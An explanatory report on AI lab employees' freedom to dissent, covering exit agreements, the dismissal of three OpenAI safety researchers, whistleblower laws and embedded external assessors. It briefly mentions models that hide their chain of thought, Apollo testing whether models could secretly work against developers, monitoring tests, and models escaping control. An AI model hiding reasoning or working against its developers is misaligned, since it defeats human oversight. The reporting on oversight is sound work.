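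Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is a closer comparison, since its main work is research. It dates from the company's early years and kept its name and subject when Anthropic merged it into the Institute in 2026, which suggests that a reorganisation doesn't have to break up a team. But Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge, hasn't left, so it isn't yet known how the team would fare without him.

A team can also lose influence without being closed. Google kept a group working on ethical AI after Timnit Gebru's job ended in December 2020, and two months later it appointed a new executive to oversee the work. Many of the group's members said they no longer trusted the company to let them publish, but a count of closed teams would not include this case.

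## Whether staff can dissent or work with outsiders and keep their jobs

A confidentiality agreement limits what a researcher can say if she disagrees with her lab but wants to stay there. It forbids her to disclose the company's information, even if the public would benefit, and normally still binds her after she leaves. American trade secret law has a narrow exception that lets her disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. The exception does not cover disclosure to a professor or a journalist.

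Most American employees also work *at will*, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. The law forbids dismissal for some reasons, such as race or reporting a crime to the police. A dismissed employee has to show that one of these was the real reason, and the company holds most of the records she would need.

A researcher who is dismissed would lose any shares that have not vested, and while the lab is privately owned, she can usually sell the rest only when the company arranges a sale. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. It restricts her more than confidentiality does, because it covers public facts and her own opinions.

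### The exit agreement Daniel Kokotajlo refused

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasts of AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise it. In May, Vox reported that the terms barred them from even mentioning that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested shares.

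Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times valued his vested shares at about $1.7 million, and he estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. On those figures, the family would have had at most about $300,000 left if OpenAI had cancelled the shares.

Futurism's *Sam Altman Clearly Freaked Out* quotes Altman's response to the Vox report, in which he wrote that the clause should never have been in the company's documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published incorporation papers that Altman had signed for the entity that handles employees' shares, and these contained similar powers. He may have signed them without noticing that part. But an employee who read the clause could not have known that the company would never use it.

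OpenAI soon wrote to former employees to confirm that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*, the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares and remained free to criticise OpenAI.

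The clause could silence people even though OpenAI never enforced it, since an employee only had to believe the threat. Outsiders don't know how many people signed because they believed it, so the silence of someone who left before May 2024 shows very little about what they thought of the company.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included them. He said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised concerns about safety.

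### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

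The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to allow open criticism that doesn't reveal trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

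A company could reasonably object that each employee would then decide for herself when the channels had failed. The signatories partly answered this by accepting that staff should first use an adequate internal process, once one existed. OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clauses, but that did not allow anyone to share confidential information with outsiders.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

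OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information. Korbak was on the safety team, while Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, which means making models act as people intend, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. All three were technical safety researchers, but governance researchers also write papers with professors and consult groups such as METR, so they need to know the rules on working with outsiders just as much.

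Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Balesni was trying to get the labs to agree not to build models that hide their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development.

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the technology site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the report's source. Its security staff called in several employees and asked three of them to unlock their personal phones.

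Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's messages with Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR, which has since hired him. Some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. They deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source.

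The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers cited how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

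Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT staff to remove it nearly a year earlier. She said she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

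On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. The table is based on long quotations from the letter and the reply in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* and Financial Express.

| Point | The researchers' letter | OpenAI's statement of 9 October | What the public has not seen |
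|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of information | They kept to the company's norms at the time, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material | They broke "clear policies", and the investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter describes | The policies, the information and the further breach |
| The leak about Astra | They were not the source | No answer | Whether OpenAI found the source |
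| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their work, and board members and executives knew about it | Many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety groups | The messages and any written permission |
| Freedom to object | The dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak | OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | The investigators' findings |
| Outside assessors | OpenAI must keep its promise to embed them | It is finalising the contracts | The full contracts |
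| Reading models' reasoning | OpenAI must preserve the ability to do it | It agrees, and thinks the whole industry must commit to it | Which designs OpenAI would give up |
| Rules for working with outsiders | OpenAI should set them out clearly | No answer | Any general rules for staff |

OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations is weak evidence of its motives because, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, the company would have expressed strong support whether or not it meant it. Announcing clear rules for outside work would have been more convincing, and OpenAI could have done so without discussing anyone's employment record.

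The further breach is the most important unknown. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", again without public details. If OpenAI has good evidence of such a pattern, it may have had to dismiss the researchers. It usually keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable, but the three have already described their cases publicly and could consent to OpenAI publishing the evidence. If the evidence would reveal model designs, a lawyer acceptable to both sides could read it and report a conclusion.

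The deleted messages don't settle the matter either, because their contents can no longer be used to clear anyone. A company hunting for a leak has reason to worry when staff discuss work on a channel it can't check afterwards. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

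Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to a post quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's earlier tolerance of a good deal of criticism from them is evidence against this. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and happy that he was allowed to say so. But an employer may tolerate criticism on social media and still react badly when the same people work closely with its outside investigators.

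In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his defence that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He too thinks the stated reason was a pretext. These two disputed cases suggest that sharing material with outside researchers is risky at OpenAI, even for people who think they have removed the secrets, but they don't establish a policy of punishing dissent.

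Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has a grievance, though such fear would be hard to document any other way. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, warned staff at every lab that they could lose their jobs at any moment, and that a company can break its commitments about how it will use their research.

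Clear rules on consulting outsiders would help both researchers and their employers. Suppose a governance researcher wants a law professor's opinion on a proposal to license advanced models. The company could tell her which subjects she must leave out, which messaging systems she may use and who can approve the exchange. It could also promise not to dismiss her for a conversation that followed those rules. If she broke them, the company could more easily defend dismissing her.

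### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister led product policy at OpenAI, a job close to governance research. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had fired her in January on the ground that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

Before her dismissal, Beiermeister opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. According to the Journal, she told colleagues that it could harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards would not reliably keep teenagers away from it. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

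The order of events does not establish why OpenAI dismissed her. An executive who has objected to a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a colleague can make a false complaint for reasons unrelated to the product. An outside investigator could check whether the complaint came before or after her objection, whether the managers who dismissed her were the ones she had opposed, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about other executives.

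### What whistleblower law protects

The firings led Congressman Greg Casar to write that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, as saying that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their own company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but he added that this did not make the dismissals right.

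The most specific American law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It protects whistleblowers who are *covered employees*, meaning people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, and someone in David Robinson's former job, overseeing safety reports, might too, but most economists and lawyers would not.

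For the disclosure to be protected, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a *catastrophic risk*, or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

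A covered employee can report a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. The company may not retaliate or make her sign a contract that forbids such reports. If she is dismissed and sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

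Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This is an improvement for safety staff because a middle manager can no longer lawfully keep such a report from the board.

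Balesni discussed his proposal on chains of thought with a board member and a senior executive. Under these clauses, he might have a claim if he reasonably believed that hidden reasoning created a catastrophic risk and OpenAI dismissed him for telling someone on the statute's list. SB 53 would not protect him if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told Greenblatt, even though he says the company had authorised that conversation.

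European law covers more people. The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers of every kind, including contractors, job applicants and former workers. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months.

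A worker can also go straight to the authorities. If they fail to act in time, or she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, she can go to the press and keep her protection. In court, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for treating her badly. She must be reporting a breach of the Act. A researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to use European employment rules against an American employer.

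Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to their managers, regulators or Congress. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

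### An economist with an unwelcome forecast

Suppose an economist at a lab in San Francisco writes a paper forecasting that the company's next model will put 500,000 junior office workers out of a job within two years. Her manager shelves the paper, but she thinks legislators should see it and sends it to one.

SB 53 would not protect her. Her job is to study the labour market, so she is unlikely to be a covered employee. The harm would also fall outside the Act, because lost wages are not property damage and would result from thousands of employers' separate decisions rather than a single incident. This would be true even if each of those workers lost $40,000, a total of $20 billion, or 20 times the Act's threshold for property damage.

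California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. Selling a product that replaces workers is legal, so the law would not protect a researcher who disclosed only a forecast that her company's product would cause large job losses. She would have more protection if the company had lied about her findings. If it was preparing to list its shares and told investors that it had no evidence of large job losses, she could report possible securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law would then protect her report of the false statement, but it would not give her a right to publish the forecast.

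In Dublin she would count as a protected worker under the European directive, but she would still need a breach to report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess *systemic risks*, which can include harm to society as a whole. She might argue that the company had left mass unemployment out of its assessment. That argument would be difficult to win, because the code of practice that labs can follow to meet this duty lists only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

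Grassley's bill would help her only if a court accepted unemployment as a danger to public safety or health, which seems doubtful. Tom Cunningham's complaint about OpenAI's economics team would have been even harder to bring under any of these laws, because a company that turns research into advocacy probably breaks no law. Policy researchers therefore depend mostly on what their employers promise them. A company could, for example, write the 90-day limit on publication review into its employment contracts.

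### Letters and leverage

Employees are safer if they object together. In July 2026 staff at several labs launched a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to pace AI development and calling for an international effort to slow it so that safety research could keep up. Wang counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of everyone who worked at the leading labs. A lab that dismissed a tenth of its staff would badly damage its own research.

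The petition also disclosed nothing confidential. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and a request to the government about public policy probably counts as one. A researcher in San Francisco may therefore have more legal protection when she signs a public letter against her employer's plans than when she privately asks an outside expert to check them.

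Staff pressure seems to have changed some company decisions. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also claimed to have pushed OpenAI towards working with state legislators. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Its spokesperson attributed its positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Political pressure from outside had also grown at the same time. The staff probably had some influence, but it is hard to say how much.

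Dissent is possible at Anthropic too. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and publicly criticized the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

Much of this power belongs to a small group of machine learning researchers whom labs would struggle to replace. Curi reports that competition for the most sought-after has driven pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An economist or lawyer acting alone has much less bargaining power. She can sign a petition about the pace of AI, but a dispute over one paper on job losses is unlikely to attract a thousand signatures.

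### What outside assessors can hear

An *external assessor* is an outside body that gets access to a company's models, records or staff to check its safety claims. Such a body could give employees a legitimate outsider to talk to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding external assessors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Reuters later reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what the assessors could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

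Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It argued that evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they assess. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries the Reuters account of the terms.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Based on the available details, the terms at the two companies differ a good deal.

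| Assessor | Task and access | Talking to staff | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Staff should share information outside the forbidden categories | Anthropic has no veto over findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
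| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against their developers | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others who approach it | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
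| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of its monitoring planned | Unclear | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

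The programmes had produced some results by the end of November. METR published its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research, and SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. At OpenAI, METR and a Redwood researcher spent six days investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced in October that it had also run a pilot in which METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems. The longer assessments at OpenAI had only just begun.

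An employee with a complaint would care most about the rules on talking to outside assessors. Anthropic's employees know that the company wants them to share information with METR, and they know which subjects to avoid. At OpenAI, an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list can't have a substantive conversation with the assessors until the company knows about it. The company would therefore know she was talking to them before she could complain about her manager.

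Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee's remark can be wrong or reveal a secret, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence of the people most likely to disagree with it.

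In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the approved list. It added that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

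Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains more broadly that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may meet. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the complaint is based largely on terms that the assessors themselves published. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's promise.

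METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would fix the most serious weakness for anyone who fears retaliation. OpenAI could still limit the subjects of these interviews and check the published report for secrets without learning who said what. ITPro describes the four assessor assignments at OpenAI as covering the behaviour of models and their safeguards. An economist whose forecast has been in review for a year, for example, would need an assessor with a different assignment.
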